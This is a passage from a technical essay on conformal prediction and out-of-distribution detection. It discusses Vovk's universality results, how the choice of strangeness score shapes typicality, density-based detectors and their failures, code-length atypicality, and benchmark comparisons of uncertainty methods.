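A bound on false alarms does not show that the method is good, since random scores satisfy it too. The algorithmic theory of randomness also gives a result about efficiency. In *Transductive Confidence Machine Is Universal*, Nouretdinov, V'yugin and Gammerman (2003) showed that there is a limit to how much more firmly a method could reject false labels than conformal prediction does, even if it made full use of the IID assumption.

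Their theorem compares two ideal predictors. Let D(y) be the randomness deficiency of the completed sequence when the new input has the label y. Let C(y) be the corresponding number of bits from the best ideal conformal test. For K possible labels and any false label, the theorem as Vovk restates it is

D(false) − 2 log₂ D(false) − 4 D(true) − 4 log₂ K ≤ C(false) ≤ D(false)

Both inequalities hold up to an unspecified additive constant. If the true sequence looks IID, D(true) is close to zero, so when there are few labels, the conformal test rejects a false label almost as strongly as any IID test can.

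"Almost" allows a large gap in practical problems. With ten labels, the term 4 log₂ K is about 13 bits, while a conformal p-value from 999 training examples can provide at most about 10. The unknown constant could be even larger. Vovk accepts that, strictly speaking, the theorem cannot have practical implications in this form.

He therefore restated it in what he calls the functional theory of randomness, which uses no algorithms or unspecified constants. This version compares two whole classes of tests instead of the two universal tests compared in the algorithmic version. For every test in one class, there is a test in the other that does nearly as well, and the result gives the size of the difference.

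The proofs use e-values instead of p-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if the assumption under test is true. It is like the payout on a stake of 1 at odds that do not favour the bettor, so a large e-value is evidence against the assumption. If the assumption is true, the probability of an e-value of 20 or more is at most 1/20. One divided by an e-value is a valid p-value whenever the result is 1 or less. Unlike p-values, e-values remain valid when averaged, so a proof can average over all possible orderings of the data.

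Suppose E is an e-value for testing the IID assumption and ignores the order of the training examples. Vovk converts it into a conformal e-value as follows.

1. Average E over every ordering of all the examples, including the new one. The result, F, ignores order entirely, so it measures only whether the collection as a whole looks like draws from one source.
2. Divide E by F. The quotient E′ averages 1 over the orderings, which makes it a valid e-value under exchangeability alone.
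3. Bound what the division loses. Vovk proves that there is another valid IID e-value, G, for which F(false) ≤ e(K − 1) G(true).

Together these steps give

E′(false) ≥ E(false) / (e(K − 1) G(true))

The third step works because the true and false sequences differ in only one label. If changing the last label makes an ordinary collection look extraordinary, then either the collection was already odd or the last example was special. Either way, the true sequence is itself unusual, and G reflects this.

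Suppose an IID test gives a false label an e-value of 1,000, and G is 1 for the true sequence. With two labels, the conformal e-value is at least 368. With ten labels, it is at least 41, which is much weaker but still considerable evidence against the false label. Vovk also shows that the loss must grow with the number of labels in the worst case, using a false label that encodes all the other labels in the data.

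The result is better on average. *Set and functional prediction* shows that any weighted mean of E/E′ over the possible labels is at most e, apart from a factor like G, however many labels there are. Vovk proves that no smaller constant works, using an example that again depends on a collection containing exactly one strange item.

For p-values the guarantee is weaker, because the proof converts them to e-values and back. If an IID test gives a false label the p-value P, some conformal predictor gives it a p-value P′ such that

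P′ ≤ (e(K − 1)² / δ) × G(true)² × P^(1 − δ)

for any chosen δ between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.1 and G = 1, a P of one in a million guarantees a P′ of about 0.0001 for two labels, but only about 0.009 for ten. Vovk (2026), in *Universality of conformal prediction under the assumption of randomness*, describes these results as much more practical than the earlier ones and as optimal in some respects.

### Why the theorem does not cover out-of-scope inputs

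Every version of the theorem compares a false label with the true one and weakens when the true sequence looks atypical. In the 2003 inequality, the term −4 D(true) makes the lower bound negative if the true and false labels are about equally bad. In the later versions, G(true) becomes large and the theorem no longer guarantees any evidence.

An out-of-scope input is such a case. Even the correct label gives an atypical sequence when the input is unfamiliar but its label is on the list, as with a foreign 7, and the letter y has no true label to put into the formula. Vovk says that Nouretdinov and colleagues were interested in prediction proper, but that in anomaly detection the vast difference between IID and exchangeability "might well show".

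His example of that difference is a random ordering of the numbers from 1 to N. Take N = 100. Every ordering is equally probable, so the sequence is perfectly exchangeable. But 100 independent draws from any source would almost never produce each of the 100 numbers exactly once. The uniform source gives the highest probability, which is 100!/100¹⁰⁰, or about 10⁻⁴². Hence the randomness deficiency under the IID assumption is

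log₂(100¹⁰⁰ / 100!) ≈ 140 bits

A conformal p-value based on 100 examples can't be below 1/100, so it corresponds to at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits. In this example there is no reason to expect a low p-value, because the last number is no more unusual than any other.

However, nearly all of the 140 bits come from the first 99 numbers, which also contain no repeats and have a deficiency of about 138 bits by the same formula. The last number adds only about 1.4 bits, again a factor of e. If the first 99 numbers are the training data and the last is the new input, an IID test would mostly detect a fault in the training data. The example therefore proves that the two assumptions can differ enormously, but not that an IID test would be much better at detecting a letter.

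A new input can also cause a large gap by itself. Suppose the training data are 99 different images, which is normal, and the new image is a collage of all of them. An IID source would produce 99 different images followed by their collage with a probability of at most 99!/99⁹⁹, which again corresponds to about 138 bits, but the conformal p-value can't go below 1/100. No letter contains a copy of the training set, so this case is as contrived as Vovk's label that encodes all the others, but it shows that the universality theorem can't be extended to every anomalous input.

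The optimality result thus supports separation but not typicality. If the input is in scope and some IID method could rule out the false labels, some conformal predictor could do nearly as well. But this applies to the best available strangeness score, and the one a developer chose may be far worse. Typicality has the false-alarm bound but no comparable result about power, so whether it detects a letter depends on how strange that letter is under the chosen score.

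## How the strangeness score decides what low typicality means

The strangeness score determines whether low typicality means, as intended, that an input is unlike anything in the training data. An input far from the training data can look out of scope under one plausible score, ambiguous under another and clear under a third, and the false-alarm bound holds for all three.

### A worked example

Suppose every example is a single number. Class A has 13 training examples at 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 6. Class B has 13 at 4.25, 4.75, 5.25 and so on up to 10.25, so the classes overlap between 4.25 and 6. The three new inputs are 1.25, well inside class A; 5.125, in the middle of the overlap; and 40, far from both classes.

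Each of the following scores is a reasonable measure of how badly an input fits a label.

- The distance score is the distance to the nearest other example with the same label.
- The ratio score divides that distance by the distance to the nearest example with the other label.
- The probability score is one minus the probability that a classifier gives to the label. The classifier here is a fixed logistic model with P(B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2(x − 5.125))) and P(A) = 1 − P(B), which gives even odds at 5.125.

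With 26 training examples and one new input, the smallest possible p-value is 1/27, or about 0.04, so separation can't exceed 0.96.

| Input | Distance: typicality | Distance: separation | Ratio: typicality | Ratio: separation | Probability: typicality | Probability: separation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (clear) | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.96 |
| 5.125 (overlap) | 1 | 0 | 0.37 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.81 |
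| 40 (far away) | 0.04 | 0.96 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 1 | 0.96 |

All three scores treat 1.25 as a clear A. They disagree completely about 40.

Under the distance score, the new input, 40, is 34 away from the nearest A and 29.75 away from the nearest B. Every training example is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour in the same class. The new input is therefore the strangest of the 27 under either label, and both p-values are 1/27, which is the pattern of an out-of-scope input.

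The ratio score for 40 is 34/29.75, or 1.14, with label A and 29.75/34, or 0.875, with label B. Ten training examples in or next to the overlap have a ratio of 2, because their nearest neighbour in the other class is 0.25 away and their nearest in the same class is 0.5 away. The other 16 have ratios of 0.67 or less. Both labels therefore get a p-value of 11/27, or 0.41, so the input looks ambiguous and slightly more typical than the input in the overlap, whose two p-values are 10/27. Moving the input further out doesn't change its p-values, because the two distances become almost equal and their ratio approaches 1. Every input above 18.75 gets the same typicality and separation.

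The logistic model gives the input 40 a P(B) within 10⁻³⁰ of 1. Under the probability score, the input is therefore the least strange of all 27 examples when labeled B, with a p-value of 1, and the strangest when labeled A, with a p-value of 1/27. The system would report 40 as a clear B with more assurance than it reports 1.25 as a clear A.

Under the probability score, the ambiguous input in the overlap is the least typical of the three. Both labels have a probability of 0.5 there, and only four training examples have a worse score, so both p-values are 5/27. At an error level of 20%, conformal prediction would return the empty set for this input and the single label B for the far-off one. A user who took the empty set as a warning of an unfamiliar input would wrongly flag the ambiguous input and miss the far-off one.

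### The nearest-neighbour score of 2007

The ratio score is the nearest-neighbour score that Gammerman and Vovk proposed in 2007, with the number of neighbours set to one. It is good at ordinary prediction. They report that on the postal digits it gave a confidence of at least 99% for more than 95% of test images. They also expected that a letter would receive very low credibility, but with this score, whether it does depends on how cleanly the classes separate.

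Under the ratio score, a far-off input's typicality can't fall below the share of training examples whose nearest neighbour belongs to another class. Any new input has a ratio of at most 1 when it is given its nearest neighbour's label. Those training examples have ratios above 1, so they count as stranger than the input. In the worked example the share of such examples is large, at ten of 26.

The lowest typicality a far-off image could get would be much smaller on the postal digits. Gammerman and Vovk give an error rate of 2.2% for the nearest-neighbour classifier. If a similar share of the stored digits have a nearest neighbour with a different label, then a far-off image has a typicality of at least about 2%. Their suggested minimum credibility of 5% could still flag it, but a 1% threshold never would, however many digits the system had for comparison.

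Researchers have little general guidance on which score to choose. *Inductive Conformal Prediction under Data Scarcity* (2024) compared several scores for numerical predictions and found that none was consistently best, because their performance depended heavily on the data. Researchers making such comparisons also judge a score by how informative its predictions are for in-scope inputs. The ratio score does well on digits by that standard, but this doesn't show how it handles inputs at 40.

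### Scores that use only the softmax vector

No change to the probability score's formula can fix its failure. Suppose a trained network stays fixed and turns each input x into a softmax vector s(x), and the strangeness of x with label y depends only on s(x) and y. If a smudge and a letter both produce the vector (0.5, 0.5), they get the same strangeness score for each label, so the score cannot distinguish them.

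1. For every label, the smudge and the letter have the same strangeness score.
2. The method ranks both against the same calibration scores, so each label has the same p-value for both inputs.
3. Typicality and separation depend only on those p-values, so they are the same too.

Changing the score from one minus the probability to, for example, the negative logarithm of the probability would not help either. Caprio (2025) points out in *A Category-Theoretic Analysis of Conformal Prediction* that the prediction sets depend only on the order of the scores. Any strictly increasing transformation leaves every p-value unchanged.

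With the probability score, the label with the highest softmax probability also has the largest p-value. This p-value is the typicality, and it is the share of past examples whose true label had a probability no higher than that label's. Typicality is therefore the highest softmax probability expressed as a rank among past examples. Rejecting inputs with low typicality is the same as applying Chow's rule from 1970 with a threshold whose false-alarm rate is known. Since Chow's rule detects ambiguity, typicality based on this score does too.

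This matters because the probability score and similar scores are convenient and common. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems, suggest that a minimum credibility could be a "somewhat effective guard" against out-of-scope inputs. But for the fast version with calibration data, they describe a score that measures the distance between the network's output and the label. The guard needs a different score, because if the network gives a letter the probabilities (0.99, 0.01), that distance is only about 0.014 and the letter passes just as an easy digit would.

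Retraining the network on the new input with each label, as in the original method, may separate inputs that produced the same softmax vector beforehand. Computing the strangeness score from an earlier stage of the network takes less computation. *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (2026) notes that the final prediction has to both estimate the label and measure uncertainty, and that the raw scores or hidden layers are often a more informative basis. Caprio suggests using the distance between an input's features and the average features of the training examples. These scores can distinguish two inputs with the same softmax vector if their features differ.

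Even a good score doesn't help if a later step rescales the p-values. Caprio's method for building a credal set from the label p-values requires the largest to be 1, and one way to ensure this is to divide them all by the largest. In Caprio's example, the results are 1, 0.12 and 0.08, which imply that the first label has a probability of at least 0.88. Original p-values of 0.01, 0.0012 and 0.0008 would give the same results, although no label fits, so the division removes the only sign that the input is out of scope. Caprio treats the division as a separate device and warns that it generally changes the prediction sets.

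### Measuring each class separately

Hechtlinger, Póczos and Wasserman (2019), in *Cautious Deep Learning*, trace the problem to Bayes's theorem. Most classifiers estimate the probability of a label given the input:

p(y | x) = p(x | y) p(y) / p(x)

The term p(x) measures how densely inputs cluster around x. Dividing by it discards the information that an input is rare. An outlier has a tiny p(x | y) for every class, but if the value for one class is many times larger than the rest, that class can still get a probability near 1. Hechtlinger and colleagues also observe that a method with a cut-off on p(y | x) is most likely to return an empty set when all labels are equally probable, which is when it should return all of them. The overlap input in the worked example shows the same fault.

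Their alternative uses p(x | y) directly.

1. For each class, estimate the density of its inputs from part of its training examples.
2. Calculate that density at the remaining examples of the class, and find the threshold that a share α of them fall below.
3. For a new input, return every class whose density there reaches the threshold for that class.

An outlier reaches no threshold and gets an empty set, while an ambiguous input reaches several and gets several labels. The distance score is a crude version of this idea, since a short distance to the nearest neighbours indicates a high density. It was also the only score in the worked example that gave the right reading of all three inputs.

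Each class is scored separately, so developers can add a class for the letter y without retraining the others, but the method misses useful comparisons between classes. Hechtlinger and colleagues suggest subtracting a multiple of the other classes' densities, which gives sharper boundaries. If the multiple is small, an input far from every class still scores worse than one where classes overlap, unlike with the ratio score.

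In a test on ImageNet, the basic method used 2,048 features from a trained network and a separate density estimate for each of the 1,000 classes. It returned an empty set for all 100 images of random noise, even with α at 0.01, and for 11 Jackson Pollock paintings with α at 0.5. A standard network assigned seven of those paintings to classes such as "ant" or "spider web" with a probability above 0.5.

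A more ordinary photograph was harder to flag. ImageNet has no class for boxing, and a standard network labelled a picture of Muhammad Ali standing over Sonny Liston as volleyball, with a probability of 0.38. The density method returned an empty set, but this result is reported only for α of 0.55 and above. Even at 0.5, the method misses the true label of half the in-scope images and returns an empty set for about a quarter of them, so a system set to flag the boxing match would also flag many ordinary pictures. The noise and the paintings show that class densities can identify inputs very different from the training data, but they are weaker evidence that densities can identify photographs that merely show an unlisted subject.

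The distance and density scores share another weakness. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that several similar out-of-scope inputs can make one another look normal if the system adds them to its stored data. Suppose the worked example had one stray training point at 39.75, labelled B. The new input at 40 would then be 0.25 from its nearest neighbour in class B, and its typicality would rise from 0.04 to 1.

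Averaging the distances to the three nearest neighbours would bring the typicality back down to 0.04, because the other two neighbours are still about 30 away. *Conformal Robust Set Estimation* (2026) develops a more general score of this kind, based on the distance to a measure. Averaging over three neighbours protects against one stray example, but not against a bag of misdirected forms that a clerk has labelled as digits.

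### Why density can mislead

Training a powerful model of the density of whole images and reporting any image with a low value can go badly wrong, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) found in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained a model called Glow on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of animals and vehicles, then tested it on photographs of house numbers.

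The result is in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of the density, divided by the number of pixel values in the image. A lower figure means a higher density.

| Training data | Images tested | Average bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | new animals and vehicles | 3.464 |
| Animals and vehicles | house numbers | 2.389 |
| Clothing | new clothing | 2.958 |
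| Clothing | handwritten digits | 1.833 |

The model's training data contained no house numbers, yet it gave images of them a higher density than it gave new pictures of the kind it was trained on. The average difference was about 3,300 bits per image, or a little over one bit for each of the image's 3,072 pixel values. Two other types of density model had the same problem. If the strangeness score were the negative logarithm of this density, most house numbers would look very typical.

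Generative models seem to give misleadingly high density mainly to simple images. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* (2019) found that these models gave lower density to more complex images. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) likewise describes the failure as particularly common when the new data are simpler than the training data. This would explain why the effect goes only one way, since a model that Nalisnick and colleagues trained on house numbers did not give higher density to the animals and vehicles.

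This result is possible because the densest point of a distribution need not resemble its samples. A normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with mean 0 and variance 1 in each, is densest at the centre, but almost every sample is about √3072, or 55, away from it. In a follow-up paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) therefore test whether an input's density is close to the usual value for training data, and treat an unusually high density as suspicious too. Their "typicality" means this closeness, not the largest label p-value. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the difficult cases, but an unfamiliar image with an ordinary density would still pass.

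One might blame these failures on the models, which only approximate the true density. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, argue that a perfect model would not solve the problem, because density depends on the units in which someone records the data. If z = f(x) is an invertible change of coordinates in one dimension, then

p(z) = p(x) / |f′(x)|

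Changing how a quantity is recorded lowers its density where the change spreads points apart and raises it where the change pushes them together. Take a quantity x between 0 and 1 with density 2x. The value 0.9 has a density of 1.8 and the value 0.1 has a density of 0.2, so 0.1 looks like the outlier. If someone records x⁴ instead, the density becomes 1/(2x²), which is about 0.6 when x is 0.9 and 50 when x is 0.1, so 0.9 looks like the outlier. Recording x² gives both a density of 1. All three records contain the same information, since each can be converted to the others.

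Le Lan and Dinh prove that, under mild conditions, a change of coordinates can make any distribution uniform. Every input then has the same density, so neither low density nor the test by Nalisnick and colleagues can single any out. Other changes of coordinates can rank the points by density in any order. Le Lan and Dinh propose that, with unlimited data, an anomaly detection method should give the same answer in every coordinate system, and they show that density methods don't.

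A change of coordinates can reverse the order of the density values. This weakens Hechtlinger and colleagues' argument that the class-by-class method can work in high dimensions without an accurate density because only the order matters. In practice, nobody picks coordinates to cause trouble, and some choices clearly work better than others. Le Lan and Dinh conclude that users should state their prior knowledge about what counts as an anomaly. Choosing coordinates is one way to state that knowledge, even when the developer does so without noticing.

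### What learned features leave out

Hechtlinger and colleagues measured density in the features of a trained network instead of in raw pixels. Such features usually reflect a picture's content much better than pixels do, but a network that learns to separate its known classes may discard other differences.

In the worked example, suppose the network replaces each input x with the feature min(x, 10.25), which a single rectified linear unit can produce. This leaves every training example unchanged, so the training error doesn't reflect the lost information. The input at 40 becomes 10.25, the same value as a B. The distance score, which was reliable before, now gives it a typicality of 1 and a separation of 0.96. No score based on this feature could tell the two apart, by the same argument as for the softmax vector.

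An experiment by Hechtlinger and colleagues suggests that a milder form of the problem occurs with real images. They trained a network to classify faces as male or female on CelebA, where all the faces have a similar position and angle. It was 96.3% accurate there but only 57.7% accurate on IMDB-Wiki, a more varied collection. They then applied the density method to the network's features. On CelebA, almost all the method's errors were empty sets. On IMDB-Wiki, it also made many false predictions or, at cautious settings, returned both labels for many faces, marking unfamiliar pictures as ambiguous. It was still more useful than the original classifier. The experiment can't show whether the features or the density estimates were at fault.

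### Atypicality as a shorter description

A different line of work goes back to Kolmogorov's idea that a sequence is atypical if it has a short description. Høst-Madsen, Sabeti and Walton (2017), in *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, turn it into a definition that a computer can apply. A sequence is atypical if a code that adapts to the sequence itself describes it in fewer bits than the best code for typical data:

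C_t(x) − C_a(x) > 0

The typical code length C_t is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability of x under the typical source. C_a is the code length from a universal source coder, a compression method that needs no advance knowledge of the source. C_a must include everything a receiver would need to decode the message, such as a marker that the sequence is exceptional. Otherwise, a complicated enough code could make any data look atypical.

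Suppose the typical source is a fair coin, so C_t is 1 bit per toss. The alternative code describes a sequence of l tosses by its share of heads q. Its length is approximately

C_a = l H(q) + 1.5 log₂ l + τ

where H(q) is the entropy of a coin with that share of heads. The middle term pays for stating the length and the share of heads, and τ is the cost of the marker. With 100 tosses and a τ of 10 bits, the overhead is about 20 bits. A run of 100 heads takes 20 bits instead of 100, so it is strongly atypical. A sequence with 76 heads takes 99.5 bits and just qualifies, while one with 75 takes 101.1 and does not. With 1,000 tosses, 593 heads are enough.

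The test needs both code lengths. With only C_t, it could never detect the run of heads, because a fair coin gives every sequence the same probability. With only the compressed length, it could not distinguish a coin that lands heads a third of the time from one that lands heads two thirds of the time, because their sequences compress equally well.

At this setting, 100 fair tosses qualify with a probability of at most about two in a million. Høst-Madsen and colleagues call such a sequence intrinsically atypical and do not count it as a false alarm. Their example is a casino whose security staff would want to investigate a long winning streak whether it came from fraud or luck. Telling the two causes apart matters more in a sorting office, because an untidy digit and a letter of the alphabet need different treatment.

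If two models describe the same data, comparing their codes gives a ranking that stays the same when the coordinates change, unlike a ranking by a single density. The change divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels out in the comparison. *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models* similarly compares an image's density with an estimate of its complexity, which removes much of the bias toward simple images.

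However, someone has to choose the second code. Kolmogorov's measure would allow every possible program, but no computer can calculate it. Høst-Madsen and colleagues replace it with coders that look for statistical regularities. In Levin's election example, where the third decimals follow the digits of π, such a coder would find nothing, because those digits have no statistical pattern it could use.

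The choice is even easier to see with measurements than with symbols. In a companion paper with the same main title, *Data Discovery and Anomaly Detection Using Atypicality*, Sabeti and Høst-Madsen (2017) note that real numbers have no equivalent of a universal source coder. They instead try a collection of general signal models and hope that one of them approximates the data better than the typical model does. An anomaly goes undetected if none of these models gives a shorter description of it than the typical model does.

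Code-length atypicality doesn't use labels either, so it could replace typicality but not separation. A developer could use the difference C_t − C_a as a strangeness score and get the usual bound on false alarms, but the system would still need a second score to recognise a smudge.

### The appeal to the universal test

A defender of the randomness approach can reply that this objection applies only to imperfect substitutes for the universal test. The universal test doesn't require choosing a strangeness score, because it already includes every computable one. If the distance score flags the input at 40, the universal test will too, up to a constant factor.

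A small computable version of this takes the smallest of each label's p-values under the three scores from the worked example and multiplies it by three to allow for the three attempts. The result still satisfies the false-alarm bound.

| Input | Combined typicality | Combined separation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (clear) | 1 | 0.89 |
| 5.125 (overlap) | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| 40 (far away) | 0.11 | 0.89 |

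The combined test classifies all three inputs correctly without requiring anyone to know in advance which score would work. But the distance score had to be included, and multiplying by three raised the smallest possible value from 0.04 to 0.11.

A longer list makes this problem much worse. With 999 training examples and 1,000 scores that all count equally, the smallest possible p-value becomes 1 after multiplication by 1,000, so the system can never report anything. The universal test avoids this by multiplying the kth score's p-value by 2^k, which favours scores near the top of the list. The fifth score can bring the combined value down to 0.032, but the sixth can bring it down only to 0.064. At a threshold of 5%, only the first five scores on an infinite list can lead to a report, and the developer has to decide which five those are.

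## How both approaches have performed in experiments

Testing whether a method separates out-of-scope inputs from ambiguous ones requires clear, ambiguous and out-of-scope inputs. Most published tests leave out the ambiguous group, which can make a poor method look perfect. For example, suppose a digit classifier gives lopsided softmax probabilities for clear digits and nearly even ones for letters. A detector that flags every image with nearly even probabilities as out of scope would get an AUROC of 1 on a test with only clear digits and letters, but in use it would also flag ambiguous digits, such as smudged ones.

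Malinin and Gales found that total entropy detected out-of-scope images better than mutual information did, although mutual information is the part of total entropy that should respond to unfamiliar inputs. Mukhoti and colleagues explain this result by noting that standard image collections contain few ambiguous images. The aleatoric part is therefore small for almost every in-scope image, and including it in the total does little harm to detection.

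### Ambiguous digits and clothing

In their own test, Mukhoti and colleagues used three networks to measure how well two scores separated images of digits, clear or ambiguous, from images of clothing. One score was softmax entropy. The other was feature density, which they estimated by fitting a normal distribution to each class's features in a late layer.

| Network | AUROC of softmax entropy | AUROC of feature density |
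|---|---|---|
| LeNet, a small early design | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16, a deeper design | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalisation | 0.830 | 0.999 |

Entropy did about equally well in all three networks, but density ranged from worse than entropy to almost perfect. The difference depends on whether the network keeps unlike inputs apart. Mukhoti and colleagues want the distance between the features f(x) and f(x′) of two inputs to stay within fixed multiples of the distance between the inputs themselves:

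K_L · d(x, x′) ≤ d(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ K_U · d(x, x′)

The feature min(x, 10.25) from the previous section breaks the first inequality because it gives 10.25 and 40 the same value. ResNet-18 comes closer to satisfying both inequalities. Its residual connections add a layer's input to its output, which helps preserve differences, and spectral normalisation limits how far a layer can stretch them. In a further test on photographs, the residual connections seemed to matter more than spectral normalisation.

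Density did not separate the ambiguous digits from the clear ones, so the full method checks density first and uses softmax entropy only if the image is familiar. A user of typicality and separation likewise checks typicality first.

Mukhoti and colleagues also explain why a single network's entropy is so erratic on unfamiliar images. Suppose an ensemble's total entropy is 1 bit for both a smudge and a shoe, but its mutual information is 0.1 bits for the smudge and 0.6 for the shoe. The members' average entropy is then 0.9 bits for the smudge and 0.4 for the shoe. At least one member must therefore be more certain about the shoe than about the smudge, and a developer who trains only one network may get a network like that.

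A second experiment tested whether the method avoids requesting useless labels. The pool held 1,000 clear digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones, and the model chose five images at a time for labelling. With feature density, accuracy reached 70% after 240 labels. With softmax entropy, which kept selecting ambiguous digits, accuracy peaked at about 50%.

The digit result is the clearest published success at separating out-of-scope inputs from ambiguous ones, but its out-of-scope inputs were images of clothing, which look very different from digits. Feature density did less well on harder photographs. For networks trained on ImageNet and tested on ImageNet-O, a deliberately difficult collection of objects outside the training classes, its best AUROC was 0.632. An ensemble of the same networks reached 0.580 with mutual information, and softmax entropy was no better than chance. This test had no separate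 group of ambiguous images.

### Do the two estimates measure different things?

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 methods on ImageNet. Twelve of them produce a range of predictions, from which the entropy formula gives an aleatoric and an epistemic estimate. For each of the twelve, Mucsányi and colleagues ranked the images by each estimate and calculated the rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and around 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations were between 0.78 and 0.99, so an image with a high value on one estimate nearly always had a high value on the other, and the second estimate added little information.

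Some correlation is unavoidable because ImageNet has fewer training examples near its ambiguous images, which makes those images less familiar to the model too. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this effect accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, and they attribute the rest to the formulas.

Mucsányi and colleagues tested the two kinds of uncertainty in separate tasks. For the epistemic task, they mixed ordinary photographs with copies degraded by noise, blur and similar corruptions. The method of Mukhoti and colleagues came last, with an AUROC of 0.675. The Mahalanobis method, which measures how far an image's features lie from the nearest class average, came first. But it was the only method they had trained to detect these corruptions at this strength, and it lost its lead when the corruptions were stronger.

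This task is a poor substitute for detecting letters because a blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat, so the correct label is on the list. Enough blur can also make a familiar object ambiguous. Feature density's poor result here shows that its good performance on digits and clothing does not carry over to every kind of unfamiliar input, but it does not show that the method fails on objects outside the label list.

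For the aleatoric task, several people had labelled each photograph, and the entropy of their labels was the correct value. Nearly all methods had a rank correlation of 0.37 to 0.46 with this entropy. The Mahalanobis distance was unrelated to it, which is an advantage in a measure of unfamiliarity. When Mucsányi and colleagues paired this distance with the uncertainty of an ordinary softmax network, the correlation between the two was only 0.15. Like the method of Mukhoti and colleagues, this pair measures familiarity directly instead of splitting total uncertainty into parts.

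De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, reject correlation as a test of whether a method separates ambiguity from unfamiliarity, because correct estimates of the two must be correlated if ambiguous images really are less familiar. They propose instead that each estimate should be consistent, meaning it rises with the quantity it should measure, and orthogonal, meaning it does not respond to the other quantity. Consistency alone is too weak, because total uncertainty rises with both quantities and would pass as an estimate of either. Their Uncertainty Disentanglement Error measures how far a method falls short of both conditions.

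To change one quantity at a time, de Jong and colleagues ran two experiments.

1. They trained on between 1% and 100% of the data. Epistemic uncertainty should fall as the share grows, while aleatoric uncertainty should stay the same.
2. They shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels. Aleatoric uncertainty should rise, while epistemic uncertainty should change little.

In tests on small photographs, pictures of clothing, wine measurements and brain signals, no method was fully orthogonal. The entropy formula's aleatoric estimate had a correlation of about 0.6 with true epistemic uncertainty. That estimate usually rose as the training set grew, which fits Alamri and colleagues' finding that flexible networks are overconfident when trained on few examples. An alternative that predicts a variance for each raw score did worse, with a correlation above 0.725 between its epistemic estimate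 and true aleatoric uncertainty.

On ImageNet, an ensemble trained from scratch produced an epistemic estimate that met both conditions, but its aleatoric estimate failed the second. This weakens the conclusion that Mucsányi and colleagues drew from correlations alone. Their figure of 0.45 for the unavoidable part also relies on the models' own epistemic estimates, so it does not settle the dispute.

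De Jong and colleagues motivate their work with the choice between asking a person about an unfamiliar object and retaking an unclear picture. But their experiments varied only the amount of data and the label noise, and used only in-scope test inputs. An uncertainty estimate can respond correctly to both changes and still be low for an out-of-scope input, such as a letter given to a model trained on digits.

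Li and colleagues argue that the first condition even works against detection. With unlimited labelled digits, a sorting office's classifier would have no epistemic uncertainty about the digits' labels, but it could still be shown letters of the alphabet. They tested this with a classifier for aeroplanes, dogs and trucks, using the Laplace approximation on its last layer. As the training set grew, the plausible models became more alike, and detection of out-of-scope images got worse until it approached that of a single network.

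### Credibility on letters and photographs

*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) used a conformal method for neural networks to test typicality on letters, a test the early digit experiments did not include.

1. Record the output of every layer for all training images.
2. For a new image, find the 75 training images with the most similar output in each layer.
3. For each possible label, count the neighbours, over all layers, that have a different label. This count is the strangeness score.
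4. Compare the count with those of held-back calibration images to get a label p-value.

The experiment used two networks, one trained on handwritten digits and the other on photographs of house numbers. For unfamiliar images, the table gives the average typicality and the average highest softmax probability.

| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Average typicality | Average highest softmax probability |
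|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | letters A to J in computer fonts | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | animals and vehicles | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | house numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

Typicality was clearly low on letters, averaging 6%. For ordinary digits the average must be at least about 50%, because the true label's p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, or tends to be higher if scores tie. But the average alone does not determine how many letters a threshold would catch. If every letter had a typicality of 6%, a threshold of 5% would catch none.

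The comparison with softmax is also less one-sided than it looks, because softmax's average of 33% is a large drop too. With ten labels, the highest softmax probability can't fall below 10%, and on ordinary test images it was almost always above 80%. For a fair comparison, Papernot and McDaniel would have had to report how well each measure separates letters from digits, for example with the AUROC.

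The experiment had no separate ambiguous group, and the strangeness score might not distinguish ambiguous smudges from out-of-scope letters. The score counts the neighbours whose label differs from the one being tested. Suppose each image has 300 neighbours across a network's four layers. If half of a smudge's neighbours are 4s and half are 9s, it scores 150 for either label. Clear digits usually have very few neighbours with a different label, so both of the smudge's p-values could be tiny and it would look out of scope. A letter whose neighbours are all 4s would score zero for the label 4, however far away those neighbours are, and so could look like a clear 4.

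Papernot and McDaniel looked for test images on which the method assigned a high typicality to a label other than the recorded one. Many of these images were mislabeled, and some were ambiguous, such as a 5 that the writer had apparently corrected to a 0. Ambiguous images can therefore score as typical, but this result does not show how often they do.

They also judged typicality by whether it matched accuracy, so the classifier should be right on about 30% of images with a typicality of 30%. A p-value does not have to match accuracy. If a classifier is almost always right, it correctly reads most ordinary digits with a typicality of 30%, because their handwriting is only slightly unusual.

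Attackers can raise an image's typicality. Papernot and McDaniel altered images so that the first layer's output resembled its output for another class. The altered images fooled the classifier in 19.6% of cases for handwritten digits and 70.0% for house numbers. Many of the successful ones were also ambiguous to a human reader, so the attack had partly changed what those images showed.

### Ageing malware classifiers

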